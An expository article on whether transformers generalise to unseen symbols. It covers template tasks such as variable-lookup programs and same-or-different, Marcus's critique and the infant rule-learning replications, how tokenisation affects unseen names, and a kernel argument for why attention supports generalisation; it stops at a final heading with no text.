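# Reasoning with unseen symbols as a test of whether transformers generalise beyond memorised data

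## Learned rules and stored examples

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network's weights are numbers that start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's answers fit a set of examples. A network that fits its examples perfectly may have learned a general rule, or it may have stored the examples. To find out which, researchers test it on problems that follow the same patterns as the training examples but use names that appear in none of them.

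Take two short programs:

- `a=1; b=-1; print(a)`, whose answer is +1
- `a=1; b=-1; print(b)`, whose answer is -1

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, trained small transformers on many versions of these two programs, each with random variable names, then tested the transformers on the same programs with new names. Performance on the new names improved as the training set grew, but it became good only after a very large number of examples for such a simple task.

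### Two ways to fit the same programs

A model could fit the training programs by storing a table that lists each program, character by character, next to its answer. It could also learn a rule that finds where the program gives a value to the name inside the brackets and answers with that value.

| Program | In the training set? | Stored table | Lookup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a=1; b=-1; print(a)` | yes | +1 | +1 |
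| `a=1; b=-1; print(b)` | yes | -1 | -1 |
| `c=1; d=-1; print(d)` | yes | -1 | -1 |
| `q=1; r=-1; print(q)` | no | no entry | +1 |

The two methods give the same answers on the first three programs, so no score on the training set can distinguish them. They differ only on the fourth, for which the table has no entry. A trained network has memorised if its correct answers depend on weights tuned to particular names or strings, even though it contains no literal table. Such a network cannot answer reliably when given a new name.

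These two programs also allow a simpler rule than the one above. The first variable always holds 1, so a network can answer +1 when the printed name matches the first name and -1 otherwise, without reading either value. This rule also works on new names. A network that passes has therefore learned to match any names, but it may not have learned to run the program.

Matching is nonetheless what matters for names, because a variable name in a program is a placeholder that serves only to match its other occurrences. If every `a` becomes `x` and every `b` becomes `y`, the program still prints the same thing. Computer scientists call this alpha-renaming. Different names must get different replacements. If both become `c`, the program reads `c=1; c=-1; print(c)` and prints -1, whether the original printed `a` or `b`.

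In logic and mathematics, consistently renaming a variable doesn't change what a statement means. "For every x, x + 0 = x" states the same fact with y in place of x. Similarly, someone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can conclude "frum" without knowing what either word means. A system that follows a proof or program but not a copy with its variables renamed has made a mistake, since the two mean the same thing. But this mistake is easy to learn. Programmers choose names like `total` or `max_length` to hint at what a variable holds, so reading the name as a word can often help a model trained on ordinary code.

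### What the test changes

Learned models are usually tested on examples from the same source as their training examples. If that source has only a few hundred variable names, nearly every name in the test data will also have appeared in training. A test is "out of distribution" when its examples come from a different source. The term covers many kinds of change, such as longer programs, new commands and a different writing style. Here it means only that the names change while the patterns stay exactly the same.

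Boix-Adserà and colleagues draw training names and test names from two alphabets with no symbol in common. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, use the same design for an even simpler task, classifying two symbols as the same or different. They train the network on a fixed, limited set of symbols and draw new ones for every test input. A network that has learned what "same" means should score perfectly on these unseen inputs.

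Recombining familiar names would make a weaker test. If training includes `a` and `d` but never in the same program, a network that had only memorised whole strings would fail on `a=1; d=-1; print(a)`. But a network could still get it right by having learned a separate rule for each name that recognises when that name appears twice. Only a name from outside the training data shows whether the network has one rule for all names.

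### Marcus's argument and the infant study

This way of testing is older than transformers. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Marcus (1998) used it to argue against the view that networks of simple units can explain human thought without symbols or variables. An input, described as a list of features, lies inside a network's "training space" if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any value is unfamiliar. Marcus argued that the popular networks of his day could generalise inside the training space but could not apply a learned relation outside it.

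In one of Marcus's simulations, a network had to copy a string of ten binary digits. It learned the task when he trained it on all 1,024 strings. When he trained it only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, it failed on odd ones. Given ten ones, for example, it produced nine ones followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of layers made no difference. Marcus points out that the network's answer is a reasonable guess, because the last digit of the output was never 1 in its training data. People asked about a similar table of strings consistently guess that the rule is to copy.

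A second simulation is closer to the problem of names. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". He then gave it "a blicket is a", which people tend to complete with "blicket". Depending on its random starting weights, the network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes made no clear prediction.

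The learning rule causes this failure. These networks had separate input and output units for every word. Back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting weights, changes the weight of each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The input unit for "blicket" is inactive throughout training, so its outgoing weights never change. The weights into each output unit change according to that unit's own error, independently of the others, so practice with "rose" does not train the "blicket" output unit to copy. By this reasoning, a network that had learned "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on a thousandth word that was absent from training.

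The half of Marcus's argument about inputs applies to the two programs, because a new variable name is a new input, but the half about outputs does not, because the answers +1 and -1 both occur in training. Marcus also limited his claim to what such networks learn, not what they could represent with the right weights, and he named other designs, with explicit mechanisms for variables, that could generalise outside the training space. Even for networks without attention, the results are mixed. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks fail on new symbols under common training methods, while Tong and Pehlevan find that some of these networks succeed at the same-or-different task.

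Marcus's case also needed evidence that people extend patterns to new items, and evidence from very early in life would make it stronger. In 1999 he and three colleagues reported an experiment with seven-month-old infants. Each infant heard about two minutes of synthetic speech made up of three-syllable sequences, which all followed the pattern ABA ("ga ti ga") for some infants and ABB ("ga ti ti") for others. The researchers then played sequences of both patterns built from new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked towards the source of the sound. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, on average by about 40 percent.

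Two more experiments addressed simpler explanations. In one, the researchers chose the syllables so that infants could not detect the pattern from features of the consonants, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The other compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing a repetition. All 16 infants showed the effect. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn abstract, algebra-like rules, and reported that a simple recurrent network could not do the task. McClelland and Plaut, who worked on neural network models of the mind, replied that the data might equally reflect statistical learning.

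The finding itself has since become doubtful. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recorded syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking time between the patterns. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) followed in September 2026 with a much larger study, *ManyBabies 3*. They tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, with new syllables chosen to suit many languages, and analysed the data from 650 of them. They also found no effect, and estimated that the data are about 30 times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring made no difference.

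Visser and colleagues do not rule out that infants can learn such rules, but suggest that they may show this ability only under particular conditions. They also leave open whether rule learning, where it occurs, requires symbols. The 1999 result is still a poor benchmark for networks. This weakness does not undermine Marcus's argument about networks, because the argument rests on the learning equations and his simulations, and because adults clearly can do what he describes. After seeing a few strings of letters reversed, they will also reverse a row of unfamiliar squiggles.

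### The parts of a transformer

Marcus was writing about networks in which each word had its own unit and connections. Transformers are laid out differently, which directly affects how they handle new names.

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. The program `a=1; b=-1; print(a)` has twelve tokens if `-1` counts as one. The network then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents that token. Both occurrences of `a` get the same embedding, and the network adds information about position to distinguish them. An unseen name also has an embedding because it is in the vocabulary, but it occurs in no training example, so in the simplest case its embedding keeps its random initial values.

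Next comes attention, the part that moves information between positions. An attention head works like a lookup in a dictionary, except that it returns a weighted mix of all the entries instead of a single one. It uses four matrices, which are grids of trained weights:

- The query matrix turns the vector at a position into a query, which describes what that position is looking for.
- The key matrix turns the vector at every position into a key, which the head compares with the query.
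- The value matrix produces what each position will hand over if its key matches.
- The output matrix converts the resulting mix into a form that the rest of the network can use.

Suppose, for example, that an earlier layer has gathered the program's assignments into two records, one for `a` with the value +1 and one for `b` with the value -1. Let the key for `a` be (2, 0) and the key for `b` be (0, 2), and let the printed name `a` produce the query (2, 0). The head multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a score of 4 for the first record and 0 for the second. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. The weighted sum of the values is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (-1), or about 0.96, close to the right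 answer of +1. With `print(b)`, the query would be (0, 2) and the result about -0.96.

The same calculation for all positions at once fits on one line. If X is the matrix with one row for each token, Boix-Adserà and colleagues write a head as

$$\mathrm{softmax}(X W_K W_Q^T X^T)\, X W_V W_O^T$$

where the four W's are the key, query, value and output matrices. (Many texts put the query matrix before the key matrix. Training sets both, so only the labels differ.) None of the four belongs to any particular token. The head applies the same weights to `a`, to `b` and to a name it has never met, which is not true of the word units in Marcus's simulations.

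A layer usually has several heads working in parallel, followed by a fully connected layer. The fully connected layer takes weighted sums of the numbers at one position and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, without using numbers from any other position. The transformers that Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained on the two programs were tiny by current standards, with two layers, 16 heads in each, and embeddings of 128 numbers.

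The last part is the unembedding, which turns the final vector into an answer. For the two programs, it only has to produce one number, near +1 or near -1. In a language model, it holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary and uses these vectors to score how likely each token is to come next. If a program stores a word in a variable and prints it, the right answer may be a token that no training example contained, and the network then has to give that token the highest score.

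## How the test is built

Replacing the variable names with Greek letters turns the two programs into the patterns `α=1; β=-1; print(α)` and `α=1; β=-1; print(β)`. Boix-Adserà and colleagues call such a pattern a template. Its Greek letters are wildcards, and replacing them with symbols produces an example. The rest of the template, such as the equals signs, the numbers and the word `print`, consists of regular tokens, which stay the same in every example.

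### Templates and matching

Each position in a template holds either a regular token or a wildcard. A substitution replaces each wildcard with a token, using the same token everywhere that wildcard occurs and different tokens for different wildcards. A string matches the template if some substitution produces it without filling a wildcard with one of the template's regular tokens.

Formally, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of tokens and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of wildcards. A template $z$ of length $k$ is a string of $k$ items from the two sets together. A substitution is an injective function $s$ from $\mathcal{W}$ to $\mathcal{X}$, where "injective" means that different wildcards go to different tokens, and $\mathrm{sub}(z,s)$ is the filled-in string. Then a string $x$ matches $z$ if, for some $s$,

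$$x = \mathrm{sub}(z,s) \quad \text{and} \quad s(\mathcal{W}) \cap \{z_1,\dots,z_k\} = \varnothing$$

The right-hand condition means that the substituted tokens and the template have no token in common. Boix-Adserà and colleagues illustrate the definition with the template ααβST, in which S and T are regular tokens:

| String | Matches ααβST? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| QQRST | yes | α is Q and β is R |
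| QQQST | no | α and β would both be Q |
| QQSST | no | β would be S, which the template already contains |

Both restrictions prevent accidental repetitions. If two wildcards could share a token, the template αβ, which is meant for two different symbols, would also match AA. If a wildcard could take a regular token from its own template, a variable could be called `print`, and `print=1; b=-1; print(print)` would count as an ordinary example.

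A template task consists of several templates, each with a label. The templates must be disjoint, meaning that no string matches two of them, because otherwise a string could have two right answers. Suppose αβ has the label -1 and αS has the label +1. The string QS matches both templates if α is Q and β is S, so it has no single correct label. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) uses templates that contain only wildcards, and fills different wildcards with different tokens so that each sequence belongs to exactly one template.

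To make an example, a program draws a template at random, draws a substitution at random, fills in the wildcards and attaches the template's label. A model generalises on unseen symbols if it gives nearly the right label to every string that matches one of the templates, even if the string's symbols never occurred in training. For a string $x$ that matches template $z$, the formal requirement on the model $\hat f$ is

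$$(\hat f(x) - f_*(z))^2 \le \epsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $f_*(z)$ is the template's label. The probability allows for chance in how the model came about, such as which examples happened to be in its training set. Since the requirement applies to each string separately, good answers on most names cannot make up for bad answers on a few.

### A small test by hand

The same-or-different task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label -1. A training alphabet of A and B gives four possible training examples, and a test alphabet of C and D gives four test examples. At least three methods fit the training examples perfectly. One is to store them in a table. Another is to count the As and output +1 if the number is even and -1 if it is odd. The third is to compare the two symbols.

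| String | Right answer | Stored table | Count the As | Compare the symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA (training) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| BB (training) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| AB (training) | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| BA (training) | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| CC (test) | +1 | no entry | +1 | +1 |
| DD (test) | +1 | no entry | +1 | +1 |
| CD (test) | -1 | no entry | +1 | -1 |
| DC (test) | -1 | no entry | +1 | -1 |
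| **Test score** | | **0 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

A model that counts As gives the same answer for every test string, because none of them contains an A, and that answer is right half the time. A score of 50 percent on this test is therefore no evidence that the model understands "same".

A symbol shared between the training and test alphabets would invalidate the test. If the test alphabet were A and C, a rule about one letter, counting As, would give the right answer for AA, CC, AC and CA. Only the symbols that fill wildcards have to differ, but regular tokens such as `print` have to appear in both sets so that the test programs follow the same templates.

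Same and different pairs must also be about equally common. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, ran this task with pictures of 100 written characters. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible ordered pairs are "same", so a network that always answered "different" would score 99 percent. The researchers therefore repeated the "same" pairs until the two kinds were equally frequent. In their hardest version, they withheld 98 characters from training, which left two characters and four training problems, as in the table. Their own network, which has a separate memory for linking symbols to roles, passed this version, but an ordinary transformer did not.

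Boix-Adserà and colleagues also use a third alphabet, for a validation set whose names occur in neither the training set nor the test set. They train a network for 1,000 passes through the training data, keep the version that does best on the validation set, and report its result on the test set. Without the third alphabet, they would have to choose the version by its test result, which would make that result look better than it should. They draw the names for n training examples from an alphabet of n tokens, so larger training sets contain more names as well as more examples, and an improvement with size could come from either.

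### Answers that are numbers and answers that are names

In the tasks so far, the label is a number that also occurs in training. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, call this the fixed-label version. In a symbol-label task, the answer is itself a symbol. For instance, the template `print("α")` with the label α gives `print("A")` with the answer A, and `print("dog")` with the answer dog. The only change to the definition is that a template's label can now be a wildcard, and the substitution that fills the template also fills the label.

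In a symbol-label version of the two programs, the variables store names instead of numbers. One template is `α="γ"; β="δ"; print(α)`, with the label γ. The other prints β and has the label δ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues illustrate the split with lower-case names for training, such as `a="d"; b="q"; print(a)` with the answer d, and upper-case names for testing, such as `R="F"; A="Z"; print(R)` with the answer F, which was never a correct answer in training.

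In this task, the variable names determine which value to select, and the value names are what the model must copy. Guan and Bradic point out that a model may work out the rule and still fail when it has to output an unseen symbol. Passing a fixed-label task is therefore no evidence that a model can copy unseen symbols, and a model can fail a symbol-label task even when it selects the right variable.

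Some questions can be posed as either a symbol-label task or a fixed-label task. For strings of three symbols with at most two different symbols, "Which symbol is in the majority?" is a symbol-label task with the templates ααα, ααβ, αβα and βαα, all with the label α. "Is the first symbol in the majority?" is a fixed-label task because its answer is yes or no.

The format also covers simple word problems, such as "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", with the label 5. The wildcards can stand for Alice, Bob and oranges, or for Rob, Ada and apples. The 5 is a regular token, so it is the same in every example, and a network trained on this template alone could always answer 5 without using the question. Replacing the 5 with a wildcard turns the problem into copying the number from the question. The format cannot express a general rule for adding two numbers that fill wildcards, because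 each label is either fixed for the whole template or copied from one wildcard.

### Reasoning puzzles as templates

Psychologists have long used puzzles with arbitrary shapes to measure reasoning, and many of these puzzles are template tasks. The ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments are also templates, αβα and αββ.

In the distribution-of-three puzzle, the top row shows three different shapes. The second row contains the same shapes in some order, with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing shape from four options. With letters for shapes, the top row might be A B C, the second row C A and a blank, and the options D, B, C and A. The answer is B, which is option 2. The template is αβγ γα□ δβγα, where □ is a regular token for the blank, and its label is the number 2. The answer is option 2 for any four different shapes in this arrangement.

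Boix-Adserà and colleagues count 144 templates for this puzzle. The top row can always be written as αβγ, since the choice of Greek letters is arbitrary. The three shapes in the second row can appear in 6 orders, and the four options (those three shapes and one other) can appear in 24, which gives 6 × 24 = 144.

In relational match-to-sample, the solver sees a row of three symbols and two alternative rows, and picks the alternative with the same pattern of repetition. For αββ, with the alternatives γδδ and εεζ, the answer is γδδ. A row of three has five possible patterns: ααα, ααβ, αβα, αββ and αβγ. The matching row can come first or second, and the other row can have any of the four remaining patterns, so there are 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 templates. Webb and colleagues use pairs instead of triples. A pair has only two possible patterns, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 templates.

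Raven's progressive matrices, a widely used intelligence test, show a grid of figures with one missing. Boix-Adserà and colleagues treat shape, number and colour as separate problems. Each problem has 37 templates if the only rules are that a row either contains the same three items as the other rows or repeats one item. The answer is the missing item itself, so this is a symbol-label task.

These counts also show a limit of the method. A person would solve distribution-of-three with one rule, "find the missing member of the set". But if all 144 templates were in the training data, a network that had learned them as 144 separate patterns of matching symbols would do equally well on new symbols. To test for the single rule, researchers would also have to leave some templates out of the training data.

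### Two kinds of unseen symbol

A symbol can be new to a model either because it is a single token that never appeared in training or because it is a new string made up of several tokens that did.

Small experiments usually test single untrained tokens, because the researchers control the vocabulary. In *To See the Unseen*, for example, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems in which every name was one token, and kept 100 tokens out of training to use as new names. The vectors of such tokens can still change during training. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that this can pull the input vectors of unused tokens towards zero. If the model uses the same vectors for input and output, the vectors of unseen tokens can instead become nearly identical,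 which is called embedding collapse.

A new variable name usually reaches a deployed language model as a new sequence of familiar tokens. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) describes how modern tokenizers start from characters or bytes and merge frequent combinations into longer tokens, so they can represent any string. The Llama 3 tokenizer, for instance, splits the name `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, which all occurred in training even if the whole name never did.

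Deployed models have some untrained tokens. The text used to build a tokenizer often differs from the text used to train the model, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. Land and Bartolo found that such tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space, which can cause strange output in some older models. Developers also reserve tokens for later use, such as the 99 unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models.

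The two kinds of unseen symbol test different abilities. An untrained token tests whether the model can apply a rule to a vector that training on examples did not shape. A new combination of familiar tokens is a weaker test because it lies inside what Marcus calls the training space, whereas an untrained token lies outside it. But the combination adds another difficulty, because the model has to treat several tokens as one name, compare whole names and sometimes write them out in full.

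Lazić and colleagues examined this difficulty in a small preliminary study. They made up names from the 26 letters, with each letter as a token, and trained networks on names of up to two, three, four or five letters. The networks did well on new names of the lengths they had trained on, but worse on names even one letter longer. Networks trained on names of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer names short. Those trained on names of up to four or five letters had more trouble with longer names when two of them began alike, such as `abcde` and `abcdf`.

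Renaming a variable in the input to a deployed model can also change how the tokenizer splits the name. Li and colleagues changed the style of names in programs, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and checked how often a model's answer went from right to wrong or the reverse. For the 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, this happened in 10.82 percent of cases where the renaming changed how a name was split, and in 6.61 percent where it did not. The two groups contain different programs, so the change in splitting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a renaming test on such a model measures sensitivity to token splits as well as to names.

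Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, bypassed the tokenizer by replacing a word's vector with a random one. They did this in BERT models, an early family of transformers, for the noun and the adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy". They then trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the models' internal vectors. The sentence structure is enough to tell them apart, and early in BERT's training the classifier often succeeded on the random vectors. By the end of BERT's training, it did no better than chance. Small transformers trained on an artificial version of the task generally kept the ability to use context for longer with familiar tokens than with random vectors. A model that succeeds with familiar tokens may therefore still fail with untrained ones.

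Pictures fall between the two kinds. In Webb and colleagues' experiments, new characters have lines and curves like those of familiar ones, which a network can use to recognise them. When the researchers replaced the trained image-processing layers with a fixed random transformation, their own network did about as well as before, but the transformer did much worse.

### What a pass shows

A network that passes has a rule that ignores names, but only for the patterns in its training data. A network trained to distinguish αβα from αββ has learned nothing about what to answer for ααβ, and the task defines no right answer for it. The test also doesn't cover longer inputs, since all the templates in a task have the same length by definition. Passing on the two programs doesn't show whether the network could handle three variables.

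The two original templates also contain no rules that combine several steps, so a network can pass the test without being able to follow such rules. To run `a=1; b=a; print(b)`, for example, a model has to look up `b`, find that its value is another variable, `a`, and then look up `a`.

Even a perfect score on a small test cannot rule out occasional errors. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use 100 test examples, and a network that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 100 right in about one test out of 20. The result can also depend on when in training researchers test the network. Anand and colleagues found that the ability to handle random vectors can appear early in training and then vanish, so a pass by the best version of a network does not show that the final version would pass.

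### Why a failure is harder to interpret

A network may fail because it never learned the rule, or because it cannot use the new token's vector even though it applies the rule correctly to familiar names. The score is the same in both cases.

Lazić and colleagues found the second kind of problem in their logic task. Each example gives facts and rules, such as "A" and "If A then B", and asks whether a statement is true. They tested the networks with only familiar names, with one new name in the question, and with new names throughout. Standard transformers did well on familiar names but failed both other tests.

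The networks' written reasoning helps to explain why. The final answer is yes or no, as in a fixed-label task, but the network first has to write out steps that contain the names. When the question had one new name, the network often left it out or wrote a familiar name instead. Most of its errors were incorrect "no" answers, as one would expect if it could not write down the fact it had to prove. When all the names were new, embedding collapse also made them hard to tell apart.

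The researchers then trained networks with token vectors fixed at their random starting values, so that the vectors stayed distinct. These networks could handle new names, which shows that the same design can learn the rule when its token vectors are distinct. It does not prove that the networks that failed had learned the rule, because fixing the vectors may have changed what the rest of the network learned.

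A more direct check keeps the trained model's weights the same and changes only how the text is split into tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this with "glitch tokens", which they define as tokens that a model cannot correctly repeat, spell or count the characters of. They replaced each one with several familiar tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens across ten models.

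For those tokens, the model already had the ability it needed, but the single token's vector prevented it from using that ability. The result is only partly about names, because spelling a token or counting its characters requires knowing which letters it stands for, and using a variable name does not. Repeating the token is closer to `print("α")`, since the model only needs to know which token it is.

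## Why attention can carry a rule to new names

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for fixed-label tasks, a transformer can apply a rule learned on some names to names it has never seen, even though the vectors for the new names are untrained. Under idealised conditions, a transformer trained on enough examples with enough different names gives nearly the right answer for new ones, whatever the templates are. The proof treats the trained network as a method that predicts from similarities between inputs, then shows that attention makes these similarities depend on which symbols match.

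### Predicting from similarities

A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that gives the similarity of two inputs as a number. Kernel ridge regression uses a kernel to predict labels. It gives each training example a weight. To predict the label of a new input, it multiplies each example's weight by that example's similarity to the input and adds up the results. The weights are those that bring the predictions on the training examples close to their labels, subject to a penalty λ that keeps the weights from growing too large. In one formula, the prediction is

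$$\hat f(x) = y^T(\hat K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(x)$$

Here $y$ lists the $n$ training labels, $\hat K$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities between training examples, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $k(x)$ lists the similarities between the new input and each training example. The new input enters the formula only through $k(x)$, so two inputs with the same similarities to the training examples get the same prediction, even if they look nothing alike.

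A transformer makes predictions of this kind if training changes only its last layer. The earlier layers keep their random starting weights and turn each string $x$ into a fixed list of numbers $z(x)$, called its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If these weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training examples' feature lists, because each training step adds multiples of those lists and weight decay only shrinks the weights. The output for a new string $x$ is then a weighted sum of products $z(x_i)\cdot z(x)$, one for each training example $x_i$, and these products act as the similarities. With squared error, weight decay and very small steps, training converges to the formula above.

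In a finite network, the similarities depend partly on the network's random initial weights. These chance differences average out as the network gets wider, and in the limit of infinite width, where the proof works, each pair of strings has one fixed similarity.

### The template matrix

AA and BB both fit the template αα, but they have no letter in common, so a kernel may rate them as quite dissimilar. They are, however, equally similar to a string such as CD, because before training the embeddings of all symbols are drawn at random from the same distribution. Renaming the symbols one for one in both strings being compared therefore leaves their similarity unchanged, a property that Boix-Adserà and colleagues call token symmetry.

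It follows that the similarity of two strings with no symbols in common depends only on their templates. For $r$ templates, these values form an $r \times r$ matrix $N$. The entry $N_{ij}$ is the similarity between an example of template $i$ and an example of template $j$, when the two use different symbols for their wildcards and none of these symbols is a regular token of any template. For the same-or-different task,

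$$N = \begin{pmatrix} K(AA,BB) & K(AA,BC) \\ K(BC,AA) & K(AB,CD) \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the training names are so varied that two examples hardly ever share one. If we sort the examples by template, the big table $\hat K$ consists of blocks, one for each pair of templates, and nearly every number in a block equals the same entry of $N$. The exceptions are the diagonal, where the table compares each example with itself, and the few pairs that share a name by chance.

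A test string with unseen names shares no name with any training example, so its list of similarities contains only entries of $N$. This list is almost the same as the one for a training example of the same template, so the formula gives almost the same prediction for both. The proof shows that this prediction is close to the average label of that template's training examples.

This works only if the weights can give each template its own label. Let $W_j$ be the total weight of all training examples of template $j$. An unseen string from template $i$ then gets the score $N_{i1}W_1 + \dots + N_{ir}W_r$. Setting each score equal to the right label gives $r$ equations with $r$ unknowns. If $N$ is invertible, they have exactly one solution for any choice of labels. If it is not, some labels are impossible. With the matrix

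$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

for example, the first template's score is always twice the second's, so the scores can never be +1 and -1. An invertible $N$ is enough for any kernel with token symmetry to generalise to unseen symbols, given enough varied data.

### A toy case

The following kernel is an illustration and does not come from a real network. For a two-letter string $x$, let $r(x)$ be 1 if its letters match and 0 otherwise. For two strings with no symbols in common, let the similarity be

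$$K(x,y) = 1 + r(x)\,r(y)$$

Two "same" strings then have a similarity of 2, and every other pair has a similarity of 1, so

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The labels are +1 for αα and -1 for αβ, so the total weights must satisfy $2W_1 + W_2 = 1$ and $W_1 + W_2 = -1$. The solution is $W_1 = 2$ and $W_2 = -3$. If A and B are the training letters, these weights give the right answers for strings made from C and D:

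| Unseen string | Similarity to αα examples | Similarity to αβ examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 - 3 × 1 = +1 |
| CD | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 - 3 × 1 = -1 |

Without the term $r(x)r(y)$, every entry of $N$ would be 1. Both strings would then score $W_1 + W_2$, so no choice of weights could give them different scores. A fully connected network has this problem in the setting of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, because its kernel depends only on the number of positions at which two strings have the same token. That number is zero for all strings like these.

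A weak term is almost as bad as none. If the similarity were $1 + 0.01\,r(x)r(y)$, $N$ would still be invertible, but the weights would have to be 200 and -201. An error of 0.01 in one of the similarities would then shift a score by about 2, which is the whole distance between the two labels. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how close $N$ is to not being invertible. When training names never repeat, the proof's error bound includes a term proportional to the size of $N^{-1}$ divided by the number of examples.

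### Where attention gets the matches

To supply a term like $r(x)r(y)$, a network needs to compare tokens within the same string. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each position in the string, which has a 1 in the column of the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. The product $XX^T$ is then a table of matches. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if positions $i$ and $j$ hold the same token, and 0 if they do not. For the templates αβα and αββ, the tables are

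$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

ABA and CDC have the same table of matching positions, because renaming symbols does not change which positions match. In the program `a=1; b=-1; print(a)`, the names are the first, fifth and eleventh tokens. Because the program prints `a`, the table has a 1 where the first and eleventh positions meet. If it printed `b`, the 1 would be where the fifth and eleventh meet. A network needs only this difference to answer correctly, whatever the names are.

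Attention has access to the match table because it scores pairs of positions by multiplying their vectors. If the product of the key and query matrices, $W_K W_Q^T$, were the identity matrix, the score for two positions would be the dot product of their embeddings. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so this dot product is large when the two tokens are the same and close to zero when they differ. The scores would then be roughly a scaled copy of the match table, including for names not seen in training, because their embeddings are random too.

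In the network used in the proof, $W_K W_Q^T$ is random, and matches have a less direct effect. Every string ends with the same special marker, and the network computes its answer from the output at that position. Each attention head gives every token a random score from that position. If a name occurs twice, both occurrences get the same score, apart from an adjustment for position. Suppose a head scores A as 1 and B as 0. If we ignore position and the end marker, softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 for ABA, and 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 for ABB. Other names would get different scores, but the first and third weights would still be equal in every string of the form αβα, and the second and third in every string of the form αββ.

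These ties affect the similarity of strings that share no names, because the network also adds a position vector to each embedding. Two such strings are more similar when the heads attend to the same positions in both, and this depends partly on which positions have tied scores.

The proof has to show that this is enough to distinguish any set of disjoint templates. The attention kernel has no simple formula, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues expand it in powers of two settings, β and γ. A larger β makes softmax favour high scores more sharply, and a larger γ gives more weight to position. They then add up the similarities when each template is paired with itself (using two different sets of names), and compare this total with the total for every other way of pairing the templates. If the totals were equal for some other pairing, the paired templates would have to agree on five properties in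 turn:

| Property | Example of two templates that differ in it |
|---|---|
| How often each regular token occurs | αS and αT |
| Where the regular tokens stand | αS and Sα |
| Total number of matches | αα and αβ |
| Number of matches at each position | αβα and αββ |
| The whole match table | ααββ and αβαβ |

Two disjoint templates cannot agree on all five, since they would then be the same template with different Greek letters. The two programs agree on the first three and differ on the fourth.

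The term that compares whole match tables counts the entries where both tables have a 1. For two-letter strings, this count is $2 + 2r(x)r(y)$, twice the toy similarity. The term first appears in the expansion multiplied by $\beta^6\gamma^4$, so its contribution is present but very small when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are small.

Regular tokens appear at lower powers. This fits an experiment on small transformers with all layers trained, where each task used two random templates of five tokens. Performance improved quickly when the templates could contain regular tokens as well as wildcards. Such templates are often easy to tell apart without comparing names.

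The fully connected layer after attention completes the argument. $N$ is invertible if its determinant is not zero. With a cosine as the layer's nonlinear function, the determinant of $N$ for two templates is, for one choice of the cosine's shift, a positive number times

$$e^{b^2(A_{11}+A_{22})} - e^{2b^2A_{12}}$$

where $b$ is the frequency of the cosine and $A_{ij}$ is the similarity of templates $i$ and $j$ after attention alone. This is zero only if $b = 0$ or $A_{11}+A_{22} = 2A_{12}$. With the toy values, the left side of this equation is 3 and the right side is 2. For more templates, the determinant has one such exponential for each way of pairing them. Pairing each template with itself gives a total that no other pairing equals, so its exponential cannot cancel for all values of $b$.

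### The theorem and its conditions

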